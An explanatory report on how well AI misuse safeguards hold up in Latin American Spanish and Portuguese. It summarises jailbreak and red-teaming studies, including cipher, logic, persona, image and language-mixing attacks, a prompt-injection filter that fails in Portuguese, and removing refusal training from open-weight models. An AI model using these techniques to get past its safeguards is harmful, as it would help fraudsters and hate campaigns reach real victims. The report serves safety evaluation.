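# Gaps in AI misuse safeguards in Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking Latin America

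## What are AI misuse safeguards, and where could language weaken them?

AI misuse safeguards are measures that AI developers and online platforms take to stop people using their products for fraud, abuse, extremism and other harm. Some are built into an AI model, such as training that teaches a chatbot to decline harmful requests. Others are applied outside the model, such as filters, account bans and the moderation of posts on social networks. Companies designed and tested most of these measures in English first. Most Latin Americans use the same products in Spanish or Portuguese, often in a regional form of the language, and they write about banks, payment systems and public agencies that a tester in California may not know. Whether the safeguards work as well for them depends partly on language and partly on who does the testing and enforcement.

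### One fraudulent request, four layers

Suppose a user in Recife asks a chatbot, in Brazilian Portuguese, to write a Facebook post that looks like a notice from Brazil's central bank. The post should tell readers that they have forgotten money in an old account and must pay a small fee by Pix to release it. Pix is the central bank's instant payment system, and 75% of Brazilian internet users have used it, according to Cetic.br's *50 million Brazilians already use AI* (2025), which summarises the country's official household survey on technology. The central bank does run a service for reclaiming forgotten money, but the service is free, so at least the readers who know it could recognise the fraud by the fee.

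Refusal training is the first safeguard that applies to the request. A language model learns from an enormous body of text, and its developer then trains it further on sample requests and good answers. Refusal training is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. No developer can write an example of every harm in every language, so much depends on whether what the model learns from English examples carries over to Portuguese. The model also has to recognise the harm. That is fairly easy when the user makes a direct request, meaning a harmful request put plainly, and uses the word *golpe*, the everyday Brazilian term for a scam, but our fraudster can avoid that word. He may also try a jailbreak, a prompt built to make a model give help it would normally refuse. For instance, he may claim to be preparing training material for bank staff, and he can use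 slang or switch languages as part of the disguise.

Many developers add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs for harmful content. Typically it scores each text and blocks anything above a set threshold. If the developer chose the threshold on English data, and the classifier gives lower scores to the same fraud in Portuguese, more fraud gets through. The classifier can also score harmless messages too high, for example by treating any message with "Pix" and "today" in it as suspicious, and so block honest shopkeepers. In Brazil, *laranja* means an orange, but also a money mule, a person who lends a name or a bank account to hide somebody else's money. A classifier trained only on text where the word means the fruit will miss the second meaning.

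The developer also monitors accounts over time. One imitation of a bank notice may look ordinary, but four hundred variants from one account overnight are suspicious. Much of the evidence has little to do with language, such as the number of requests, the payment card, the internet address, and links to accounts the company has already banned. Language matters when an investigator, or a model assisting one, has to read the conversations to tell a fraud ring from a marketing agency. A fraudster can avoid both the guard model and the account ban by downloading an open-weight model, whose files anyone can copy, and running it on his own computer. The only remaining safeguard is then the model's refusal training, which he can remove by training the model further if he has some skill.

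Finally he posts the text. Facebook can see the finished post and the account behind it, but not the prompt. Automated classifiers scan the post, users report it, and human moderators decide some of the harder cases. Nearly everything here depends on language, including the forms victims use to complain, and a moderator needs to read Portuguese and know about the free service. If the fraudster sends the text over WhatsApp instead, end-to-end encryption prevents the company from reading it in transit, so moderation relies mainly on user reports and the account's behavior.

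Small weaknesses can compound across these layers. If each of the four independently missed one fraudulent attempt in five in English, 16 attempts in 10,000 would get past all of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each missed three in ten in Portuguese, 81 in 10,000 would get through, about five times as many. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a slang term that the refusal training never covered is likely to be missing from the guard model's examples too, and perhaps from the platform's classifier, so the same phrase may get past several layers.

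### How testers count failures

Researchers usually test a model, with or without its guard model, by sending it a fixed set of prompts and counting the harmful answers. In a hypothetical test with 200 harmful prompts in English and the same 200 in Brazilian Portuguese, a model might give harmful answers to 10 of the English prompts and 18 of the Portuguese ones. Its attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, would be 5% in English and 9% in Portuguese. Some studies report the defense rate, which is one minus the attack success rate, or 95% and 91% in this example.

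The number of harmful answers rises by 80% when the defense rate falls from 95% to 91%, although the drop in the defense rate looks small. But 200 prompts is a small sample. If we treat the two sets as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about minus 1 to plus 9 percentage points, so this test alone could not rule out that the safeguards work equally well in both languages.

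A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless. Careful tests therefore include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a bank's request for a text that warns customers about fake Pix fees. Refusing such a request is called over-refusal, and a model that refuses 12 out of 100 of them has an over-refusal rate of 12%. A low attack success rate in Spanish or Portuguese is hard to interpret without the over-refusal rate, because the model may also be refusing many harmless requests in that language.

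Researchers also have to decide which answers count as harmful. Reading thousands of them takes a long time, so they often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' answers as safe or unsafe. The judge may have the same weaknesses as the model being tested. Say it catches all 10 harmful answers in English but misses 6 of the 18 in Portuguese because it doesn't recognize the slang. The published attack success rate in Portuguese would be 6% instead of 9%, and the difference between the two languages would shrink from four percentage points to one. A judge that tends to label unfamiliar Portuguese as unsafe would exaggerate the difference instead. Studies are therefore more trustworthy when native speakers check a sample of the labels.

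### The region's languages

Spanish has more than 520 million native speakers and over 640 million potential users, including learners and people with limited command of it. Monreal (2026), in *El español supera los 640 millones de usuarios potenciales*, reports these figures, the latest from the Instituto Cervantes, Spain's public body for promoting the language. The country tables in the Instituto Cervantes' *Spanish* (2025) put about 411 million of the native speakers in Latin America, including Puerto Rico. Brazil has more than 210 million people, nearly all of whom speak Portuguese, compared with roughly eleven million people in Portugal.

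Spanish and Portuguese are usually considered high-resource languages, meaning that developers can find plenty of digital text to train on. Spanish has the second-largest share of the world's web pages, though it is far behind English, according to the Instituto Cervantes. Both languages are also included in MMMLU, a standard test that puts the same knowledge questions to models in 14 languages. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) cites MMMLU results as a sign of improving performance outside English. But the test measures what a model knows, not what it will agree to do, so a good score in Spanish does not prove that the model's safeguards work well in Spanish.

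Spanish and Portuguese also vary a good deal by region. Linguists commonly distinguish Mexican and Central American, Caribbean, Andean, Chilean and River Plate Spanish (spoken in Argentina and Uruguay). Grammar differs somewhat (an Argentine says *vos* where a Mexican says *tú*), and informal vocabulary differs a great deal. Slang for money is *lana* in Mexico and *guita* in Argentina. In the Southern Cone, a confidence trick is a *cuento del tío*, which translates literally as "the uncle's tale" and would sound like a harmless family story. Brazilian and European Portuguese differ in similar ways. A mobile phone is a *celular* in São Paulo and a *telemóvel* in Lisbon, and a scam that relies on Brazil's Pix payment system makes no sense in Portugal.

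Data sets often label a text as Spanish without recording which country it comes from. Mexican Spanish, with some 130 million native speakers, has plenty of text, but a single score for all Spanish can hide a weak result for Honduras or Paraguay. Spain also accounts for a large share of Spanish-language chatbot use. Its population is little more than a third of Mexico's, but Microsoft estimates that 44.2% of people aged 15 to 64 in Spain use generative AI, compared with 20.1% in Mexico. Much regional slang, including slang used in fraud, circulates in private messages that never reach the public web.

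The Indigenous languages Quechua, Guaraní, Nahuatl and Aymara each have more than a million speakers, but they are low-resource languages, with little digital text for training. Only 67% of Paraguayans have native command of Spanish, according to the Instituto Cervantes, and the shares in Guatemala (76%), Bolivia (81%) and Peru (86%) are also well below the regional norm. Many people in these countries speak two languages and mix them in a single message, which tests in one language at a time do not capture. In Mexico, 4.7% of the 104.9 million internet users, or nearly five million people, speak an Indigenous language, according to the *Encuesta Nacional sobre Disponibilidad y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información* (2026), a technology survey by the national statistics institute, INEGI.

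### How many people use chatbots and platforms

The table combines the 2025 speaker figures from the Instituto Cervantes with Microsoft's estimates of generative AI use in the first quarter of 2026.

| Country | Native Spanish speakers (millions) | Share of population | AI users, ages 15 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 130.0 | 94% | 20.1% |
| Colombia | 52.1 | 98% | 24.5% |
| Argentina | 46.9 | 99% | 21.9% |
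| Peru | 29.6 | 86% | 16.4% |
| Chile | 19.3 | 96% | 22.7% |
| Guatemala | 13.7 | 76% | 16.4% |
| Bolivia | 9.2 | 81% | 12.7% |
| Costa Rica | 5.5 | 99% | 28.5% |
| Paraguay | 5.2 | 67% | 12.2% |

The rate of generative AI use was 19.1% in Brazil and 17.8% worldwide. Use is still rising, and Costa Rica reached 29.7% in the second quarter, the highest rate in Latin America and the Caribbean (Murillo, 2026, *País aumenta uso de IA generativa y mantiene liderazgo en la región*).

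These estimates may be too low for the region. Microsoft derives them from data that its own products send back, adjusted for other operating systems and devices. INEGI found that 97% of internet users in Mexico go online with a smartphone and only 36% with a computer, so the estimates depend heavily on that adjustment. Brazil's household survey, with fieldwork between March and August 2025, already counted about 50 million users of generative AI aged 10 and over, or 32% of internet users. An online panel of Brazilian internet users aged 16 and over gave higher figures. Cetic.br's *Usuários de Internet que usaram ferramenta de IA generativa, por ferramenta utilizada* (2026) reports that 47% had used ChatGPT, 42% the Meta AI assistant inside WhatsApp and 30% Google's Gemini. People who answer online panels probably use more technology than other people, so the household survey is the safer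 guide to the whole country.

Company data also point to heavy use. When OpenAI (2026) opened commercial operations in Brazil in August, it announced that the country is one of ChatGPT's three largest markets by weekly users and sends it about 215 million messages a day. The number of users had nearly doubled in a year. Brazil also has the world's highest rate of use of ChatGPT's image tool and is among the five largest markets for voice. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, more than one message in ten in countries like Brazil and Colombia involves making or analysing media, compared with 7.8% worldwide. Safeguards in the region therefore have to cope with spoken Portuguese and with Spanish text in images, which tests that use only typed prompts don't cover.

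Social platforms reach far more people than chatbots do. In Mexico, 89% of internet users are on social networks, according to INEGI's *ENDUTIH 2025*. In Brazil, 80% use social networks and 92% send instant messages, the newspaper The Brasilians reported from the household survey. The fake central bank notice can therefore reach victims who have never opened a chatbot. In the poorest Brazilian households (classes D and E in the survey), 16% of internet users have tried generative AI but 60% use Pix, according to Cetic.br.

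### Three meanings of "gap"

A safeguard gap in Spanish or Portuguese may mean any of three things, and the type and strength of the evidence differ for each.

One of three possible gaps is a higher failure rate, meaning that a model gives harmful help more often when a request is in Spanish than when the same request is in English. Researchers can measure this in a controlled experiment, so it is the easiest of the three to confirm or refute. However, the results go out of date quickly because each new model needs a new measurement.

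Another gap is a harm that nobody tests for. A test set about American banks and tax forms contains no fake central bank post about forgotten money and Pix, and even a flawless Portuguese translation would not add one. Adding it requires localization, which means rewriting the test around local institutions, laws, slang and threats. The evidence for this gap comes mostly from comparing the list of tested harms with the frauds and threats that people in the region actually face, and seeing which are missing. An untested safeguard may still work. The model might refuse to write the central bank post every time, but nobody would know without testing it.

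"Gap" can also mean thinner or slower enforcement. A platform may forbid the fake notice in every language but have fewer moderators who can judge it in Portuguese, or take longer to remove it. The evidence comes largely from company disclosures about staff, often made because the Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires large platforms to report their moderators by language. These headcounts measure effort and describe how platforms serve Europe, so they are only indirect evidence of how long a fraudulent post stays up in Recife. Removal time would be a better measure, because a Pix transfer takes seconds and removing the post the next day doesn't help people who have already paid.

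## Do models refuse less often in Spanish or Portuguese than in English?

Most models refuse a plainly worded harmful request about as often in Spanish as in English. When a tester adds a jailbreak, some models are much easier to misuse in Spanish or Portuguese than in English, and others are harder. Researchers have tested Portuguese far less than Spanish, and developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments.

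### Direct requests in Spanish

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) is the broadest comparison that includes Spanish. The researchers tested six models in ten languages, using 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 520 from AdvBench, two English test sets widely used in safety research. HarmBench is the more varied and covers crime, hacking, misinformation, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. The researchers sent each request plainly, and then again using two classes of jailbreak. The first was a logic attack, which recasts the request as a formal expression. The second was an adversarial-prompt attack that earlier researchers had optimized against OpenAI's GPT-4o.

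GPT-4o was both the LLM judge and one of the six models tested. To check its labels, native speakers annotated 100 answers per language. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect), was 0.86 in English and 0.82 in Spanish, so the labels are probably about equally reliable in both languages.

The table shows the percentage of the 200 HarmBench requests that received a harmful answer. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the numerical values it learns in training.

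| Model | Direct, English | Direct, Spanish | Logic attack, English | Logic attack, Spanish | Adversarial prompt, English | Adversarial prompt, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0 | 4.0 | 61.0 | 44.0 | 15.0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 16.0 | 80.0 | 57.5 | 99.0 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0 | 5.0 | 59.5 | 32.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
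| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 8.5 | 74.0 | 69.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 4.0 | 66.5 | 57.0 | 47.5 | 23.5 |

On direct requests, the average attack success rate was nearly the same in English (7.2%) and Spanish (6.9%). Three of the open-weight models did somewhat worse in Spanish, but the differences could be due to chance. Qwen 7B failed 23 times in English and 32 times in Spanish, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +11 percentage points. Only Llama 70B showed a difference too large to attribute to chance, and it failed more often in English (27 times) than in Spanish (8 times). It also did worse in English on AdvBench, failing on 19 of 520 requests, compared with 5 in Spanish. The other five models failed on fewer than 2% of the direct AdvBench requests in either language.

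Safeguards work unusually well in Spanish compared with other non-English languages. Llama 70B gave harmful answers to 49.5% of the same HarmBench requests in Telugu, an Indian language with much less digital text, and Llama 8B did so for 54% in Bengali. General findings about "non-English" safety are therefore a poor guide to Spanish. For example, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports from a multilingual exercise with human annotators that safeguards tend to be slightly weaker than in English, especially against jailbreaks, but this is an average across languages with very different amounts of training data.

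*Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, June 2025) reported a similar result with other models and another test set, averaging results over three samples of 140 harmful prompts. On direct typed requests, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini failed 1% of the time in both English and Spanish, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL failed 2% of the time in English and 1% in Spanish. Meta's Llama 4 Scout failed 11% of the time in English and 2% in Spanish, so a Llama model again did worse in English.

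A test from October 2026 is less reassuring. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, split each of 190 direct requests into two parts: what the user asks for (a script, say, or a set of instructions) and the harmful act it would serve. They translated one part, the other, or both into Spanish, and left the rest of the sentence in English. These are the percentages of harmful answers:

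| Model | All English | Only the thing asked for in Spanish | Only the harmful act in Spanish | Both parts in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 22.6 | 21.6 |

GPT-5.4-mini refused consistently across all conditions. The other three models gave harmful answers two to four times as often when both parts were in Spanish. If we treat the columns as independent samples, the 95% confidence intervals for the increase are roughly 2 to 12 points for Gemini, 2 to 11 for DeepSeek and 3 to 18 for Mistral. Most of the increase came from translating the harmful act.

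Zhou and colleagues mainly studied whether refusals depend on which part of a request is in Spanish. Models refused less often when the harmful act was in Spanish than when the thing asked for was. The difference was 5.3 points for both Gemini and DeepSeek and 13.7 for Mistral, but only the Mistral result remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The harmful act also takes up more words than the thing asked for, so the effect may come partly from the amount of Spanish in the prompt.

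Few people in Bogotá would write an English sentence with Spanish pieces inserted by Google's translation system. The researchers also collected fully Spanish versions but left them out of their comparisons, so it is unclear whether Spanish or the mixing of languages weakened the refusals. The result still matters for bilingual users and for anyone who has noticed that mixing languages makes refusals less likely. It also shows that a model can look equally safe in two languages and still be less safe when a prompt mixes them.

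### Jailbreaks in Spanish

Jailbreaks break the near tie in the results from Atil and colleagues. Under the logic attack Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, gave harmful answers to 12 of the 200 HarmBench requests in English and 38 in Spanish, a difference of 13 percentage points. To see how much of that could be chance, take the variance of each rate, p(1 − p)/n. This is 0.06 × 0.94 / 200 for English and 0.19 × 0.81 / 200 for Spanish. The square root of their sum is about 0.032, and 1.96 times that is about 0.064, or 6.4 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 7 to 19 points. (Both languages used the same 200 requests, so a paired calculation would be more exact, but it would need the outcome of every single request.)

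Models refuse less often in Spanish than in English, though the size of the gap is uncertain. One adversarial prompt never worked on Sonnet 4 with HarmBench requests in English, but it worked on 14.5% of them in Spanish. With AdvBench requests, its success rate was 3.5% in English and 19.2% in Spanish.

All five other models were harder to jailbreak in Spanish than in English under both attacks on HarmBench, though several differences under the adversarial prompt were trivial. Under the logic attack, GPT-4o's jailbreak rate was 61% in English and 44% in Spanish, a drop with a confidence interval of about 7 to 27 points. Sonnet 4 was easier to jailbreak in Spanish, so whether Spanish speakers appear better or worse protected against jailbreaks depends on which model is tested.

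A lower rate of harmful answers in Spanish may not mean that a model has recognized the harm. Researchers develop most jailbreaks in English, and a jailbreak often depends on the model following a convoluted instruction. Atil and colleagues suggest that models are better at following such instructions in the languages they know best. When they replaced terms in the logic attack with synonyms, the rate of harmful answers also rose or fell sharply in most of the model-language combinations they tried. Translation changes every term, so word choice could explain some of the difference between English and Spanish.

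Asking GPT-4o to check its own answers removed around two thirds of the harmful ones under the logic attack, with about equal benefit in English and Spanish. The self-check reduced Sonnet 4's failures in Spanish from 38 to 5. But Qwen 7B, a much weaker model, failed more often on direct requests with the self-check. Its failures rose from 23 to 55 in English and from 32 to 50 in Spanish.

In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and translated the prompts into Spanish more carefully. They work at Appen, a company that supplies human-labelled data to AI developers. Two native speakers of Mexican Spanish translated 363 jailbreak scenarios from US English, and a third checked the translations. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with text and an image. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the team gave them to four models,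 and nine native speakers per language rated every answer for harm on a five-point scale. Any rating above the lowest counted as a successful attack, so the rates include answers that raters found only mildly harmful.

Overall, the attacks succeeded 27.8% of the time in English and 22.6% in Mexican Spanish. They succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 at almost the same rate in both languages (11.3% and 11.4%), a better result than its predecessor had in the earlier tests, although those tests used different attacks. They succeeded less often in Spanish against OpenAI's GPT-5 (18.1% in English and 11.2% in Spanish) and Mistral's Pixtral Large (50.5% and 32.0%), but more often against Alibaba's Qwen Omni (31.2% and 35.6%). The least safe of the four models was Pixtral in English but Qwen Omni in Spanish, so a buyer in Mexico who chose between those two on English scores would have picked the one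 that was less safe in Spanish.

The effect of language also depended on the type of attack. Role-play attacks weakened the most in Spanish, where their odds of success were less than half those in English. Attacks that relied on a harmful image had odds of success about 1.6 times as high in Spanish as in English. Ford and colleagues conclude that safety training is tied to English phrasing, while images get around it in any language. They reject the explanation that translated tricks are just less persuasive, because that would have weakened the image attacks too. This is not a strong argument, since images don't need translating. If translation made tricks less persuasive, the written ones would weaken most, which is close to what they found.

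The two languages also had different raters, and the Mexican raters may have had a higher threshold for calling an answer harmful. A uniformly higher threshold would not explain why Qwen Omni did worse in Spanish, but it could make the other three models look somewhat safer in Spanish than they are.

GPT-4.1-mini did worse in Spanish than in English when Derner and Batistič put the harmful request in a picture of plain text. It refused 81% of the English pictures and 73% of the Spanish ones. It failed on 5% of the English pictures and 10% of the Spanish ones, compared with 1% of typed requests in each language. The other two models did about equally well in both languages with pictures.

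### Fewer refusals without more harm

A model can refuse less often in Spanish and still give fewer harmful answers, because some answers are neither refusals nor harmful. *Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries* (Joshi, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. The paper appeared in a medical informatics journal and refers to a "health LLM", but it tested the general-purpose GPT-4 as it stood in April 2024. The researchers translated 1,000 prompts about violence, self-harm and drugs, 733 of them about violence, into Spanish and into Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. They then disguised the prompts with two cipher attacks, which encode a request to hide its meaning. People, rather than an LLM judge, classified the answers.

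| Result under the two attacks | English | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 66.6% | 60.0% | 83.0% |
| Refusal | 29.8% | 23.6% | 11.6% |
| Unclear, confused or no answer | 3.6% | 16.5% | 5.5% |

Without a cipher, fewer than 5% of a smaller sample of direct requests succeeded in any of the three languages. With a cipher, Spanish had the lowest rate of harmful answers, and Joshi and colleagues conclude that it was the least vulnerable of the three. But GPT-4 also refused less often in Spanish than in English, and gave more unclear answers instead. The coder had marked nearly all the unclear answers "not sure", a label for replies that discuss the harmful subject without giving clear guidance.

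Whether English or Spanish looks safer depends on how the "not sure" answers are counted. If we count only clear refusals and clearly harmful answers, 69% are harmful in English and 72% in Spanish. If we count every "not sure" as harmful, the rates are 69% and 76%. The "not sure" labels may also reflect the coder more than the model, because one bilingual coder handled most of the Spanish and different people coded the other languages. The much higher rate in Hindi doesn't depend on any of this.

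Over-refusal could distort the comparison too, but there is little sign of it so far. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, were each given 400 questions in Spanish and refused none. In Portuguese, one of the four refused a single question. Ordinary medical questions are an easy test of over-refusal, though, because few of them resemble harmful requests. A harder test would use requests that do, such as a bank asking for a warning about fake Pix fees.

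### Open-ended testing in Spain

Human testers change tactics after a refusal, whereas scripted prompts test every model in the same way. For *Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models* (Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues, 2025), ten testers from universities in Seville and the Basque Country held 670 conversations with three models in two three-hour sessions in February 2025. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and Salamandra 7B, a small model from the Spanish government's public AI programme. The testers looked for both biased and unsafe answers, and a colleague reviewed each failure.

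In Spanish, o3-mini failed in 29.5% of conversations, DeepSeek R1 in 31.7% and Salamandra in 43.1%. On the safety topics alone, the rates were 35%, 47% and 54%. These rates are far higher than those for direct requests in the scripted tests, partly because the testers kept going until they found a failure or felt satisfied with the model's behavior. Overloaded servers limited the DeepSeek sample to 60 conversations, compared with 349 for o3-mini.

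Nobody ran the same sessions in English, so the study shows that persistent Spanish speakers can get unsafe answers, but not that English speakers would have had a harder time. The only comparison between languages is for Salamandra, which three testers also tried in Basque. It failed in 30 of 36 safety conversations in Basque (83%) and 39 of 72 in Spanish (54%), even though its developers had focused on Basque among other languages. The exact size of the gap is doubtful because the Basque testers were a smaller group with their own habits, but the gap fits the general pattern of models doing worse in languages with less digital text.

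### Jailbreaks in Portuguese

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, presents the largest Portuguese test, MiJaBench. It has 43,961 jailbreak prompts, 25,981 in English and 17,980 in Portuguese, designed to make a model write hate speech about one of 16 minority groups. A language model wrote each prompt from a hateful statement, a fictional setting and one of four classes of attack. The team ran all the prompts on 14 models and collected 615,454 answers.

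Three LLM judges voted on each answer. On 2,112 answers that people had also labelled, the majority vote matched the human label 91.3% of the time in English and 89.6% in Portuguese. The table shows the defense rate, so a higher number is safer.

| Model | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 74% |
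| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 16% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58% | 34% |
| Average | 25% | 24% |

The averages for English and Portuguese are almost identical, but individual models often differ widely between the two languages. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave harmful answers to 42% of the prompts in English and 66% in Portuguese, while Llama 70B did so for 53% in English and 26% in Portuguese. Eight models had lower defense rates in Portuguese than in English, five had higher rates, and one showed no change. With so many prompts, sampling error is less than one percentage point per model.

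The bigger problem is that Brito and colleagues took their hateful statements from separate English and Portuguese datasets instead of translating one set. This was reasonable because hate speech depends on culture. A slur about watermelons that American readers recognize as racist, for example, means nothing in Brazil. But one dataset may contain blunter statements, which are easier for a model to spot. The mix of targeted groups also differs, with immigrants and the elderly appearing only in Portuguese, and Mexicans and Chinese people only in English. Even if Gemini's defense rate had been 34% in English as well, the model could have been safer in one language than the other, because the two sets of prompts may not be equally hard.

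Despite this problem, it is fairly safe to say that the choice of language affects these models differently, though much less safe to say that Gemini is 24 points worse in Portuguese. If the Portuguese prompts were simply harder, every model should have done worse on them, but Llama 70B did much better. The mix of groups in the prompts doesn't explain the difference between the models either. On prompts about Black people, who appear in both languages, Gemini's defense rate was about 75% in English and 43% in Portuguese, while Llama 70B's was about 67% and 82%.

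Comparing groups within Portuguese avoids this problem, and it shows that models protect some groups more than others. Averaged over the 14 models, the defense rate was 5 points above the mean for Black people and 7 points below it for the elderly. GPT-4o mini's rate was about 35% for prompts about Black people, 10% for immigrants and 8% for the elderly. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was about 49% for Jewish people and 16% for the elderly. Rates varied less between groups in Portuguese than in English, but the groups ranked in roughly the same order, and disabled people were also poorly protected in both languages.

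The Portuguese results by class of attack partly match the Mexican ones. In Portuguese, models resisted 36% of persona attacks, a form of role play, compared with 30% in English, so these too worked less well outside English. Attacks that disguise the request by changing its format or encoding worked better in Portuguese, where models resisted 28% of them, compared with 39% in English. The most effective class, which presents hate speech as a logical exercise, succeeded about 90% of the time in both languages.

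MiJaBench has no direct requests and no harmless ones, and few people have tested direct requests in Portuguese. *CLARIN-PT-LDB* (2026), a ranking of models for Portuguese, reports no known Portuguese test of safeguards before its own, which translated 939 English requests into European rather than Brazilian Portuguese. A Brazilian and Japanese research partnership tested its own small model in Brazilian Portuguese. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that this model scored clearly higher on safety than four other Portuguese-language models. Neither project set out to compare Portuguese with English.

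The widest gap in Portuguese is in a filter rather than in refusal training. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a layered defense for AI tutors against prompt injection, which is text meant to override the operator's instructions. Attacks got past the defense 25.1% of the time in English and 73.5% in Brazilian Portuguese. Its first layer checks for a list of suspicious words and phrases, too few of which were in Portuguese. Role-hijacking attacks, which try to give the tutor a new identity, never worked in English and always worked in Portuguese. A school in Brazil could therefore choose a model that refuses well in Portuguese and still lose much of its protection because the filter was written for English.

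### How far translated tests can be trusted

A translated test can show whether a model responds to the same request in the same way when only the language changes. It is less useful for showing how much harmful content a determined native speaker could get from the model. The gap between translated tests and native speakers' results is unknown for Spanish and Portuguese, but research on African languages suggests that it can be large. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), human testers who wrote their own prompts got harmful answers 76% of the time, compared with 60% for machine-translated prompts. For Afrikaans, the rates were 89% and 69%. The human testers also had several turns of conversation, so better language was not their only advantage.

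The same work traced low success rates in isiXhosa and isiZulu to poor translations that garbled the requests. Machine translation into Spanish is much better, so the error is probably smaller, but it would still tend to make the model look safer than it is. Ford's team avoided machine translation for this reason, but their translators kept the scenarios as American as the originals.

Most of the Spanish tests don't specify a language variety either. The Appen study used Mexican Spanish, but the others give no separate results for Mexico, Colombia or Argentina.

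For direct requests, the evidence supports a small and inconsistent gap between Spanish and English. A model's failure rate in Spanish is likely to be within a few percentage points of its rate in English, except in weaker models when the user mixes the two languages. With jailbreak attempts, differences of 10 to 20 points are common in either direction, so it is hard to predict which language will have the higher failure rate without testing the model. For Portuguese, it is too early to give a figure for direct requests, but the jailbreak results suggest that the gap depends on the model.

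The age of the tested models adds to the uncertainty. OpenAI has released newer generations than GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, o3-mini and GPT-5. Anthropic has replaced Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Google has replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini, the newest OpenAI model in these tests of harmful requests, dates from March 2026 and is a small version. Its near-perfect record and Claude Sonnet 4.5's level scores in English and Spanish give reason to hope that the strongest current models refuse about as often in Spanish as in English, but neither result covers Portuguese.

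Old results remain useful for open-weight models. Alibaba, Google and Meta have replaced the Qwen, Gemma and Llama versions in these tables, but they cannot withdraw or improve copies that people have already downloaded. A fraudster in Recife can still choose whichever old model refuses least often.

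## Do safeguards hold when the harm is local?

Most of the tests described so far use requests written for Americans, so they contain few of the frauds and political lies that circulate in Latin America. Researchers have begun to write localized tests, mostly for countries outside the region. Small open-weight models comply with localized requests more often than with translated ones, at least in four Asian languages. The evidence on larger models is mixed. For Latin America, there are localized prompts but hardly any test results.

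### What a translation leaves out

Suppose an English test set contains a request for a text message that impersonates the IRS, the US tax agency, and offers a refund to anyone who replies with bank details. A translator can turn this request into perfect Brazilian Portuguese, but it would still be useless to a fraudster in Recife, who would want a fake notice from Brazil's central bank about forgotten money. The two requests have little in common beyond being impersonation fraud.

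| Element | Literal translation | Localized version |
|---|---|---|
| Who the message imitates | The IRS | Brazil's central bank |
| Bait | A tax refund in dollars | Money forgotten in an old account |
| What the victim gives up | US bank details | A small fee paid by Pix |
| How a reader could spot the fraud | The IRS usually makes first contact by post | The real service is free |
| Slang that may appear | None, or a translated American term | *Golpe* (scam), *laranja* (money mule) |

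Localization could change a model's answer in two opposite ways. Requests about the IRS and bank details probably resemble many examples in developers' refusal training, while a request involving a small Pix fee looks like ordinary commerce, so the model may fail to detect the harm. But the model may have less information about the Brazilian service than about the IRS, and so write a less convincing notice. The first effect would raise the attack success rate and the second would lower it, so only a test can show which is stronger.

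Slurs and politics raise the same difficulty. In Argentina, *bolita* means a marble but is also a slur for Bolivians, and translating an English list of insults would not produce it.

### Two tests in Asia

*Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts* (Choi, Lim and Kim, 2026) compared translated and localized versions of the same requests in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. For each language, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated 500 English requests. The localized versions were made with *CAGE*, a framework that separates what an attacker wants from the cultural details. A model reduces each request to a template, then fills in the template using local news, laws and online discussions. For example, a request for an article that calls Black New Yorkers lazy becomes a template for disparaging some group in some place, and the Thai version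 targets people from Isan, in northeastern Thailand. Local experts collected the background material and reviewed the finished prompts.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and EXAONE 3.5 7.8B, from the Korean company LG.

| Language | Translated | Localized | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
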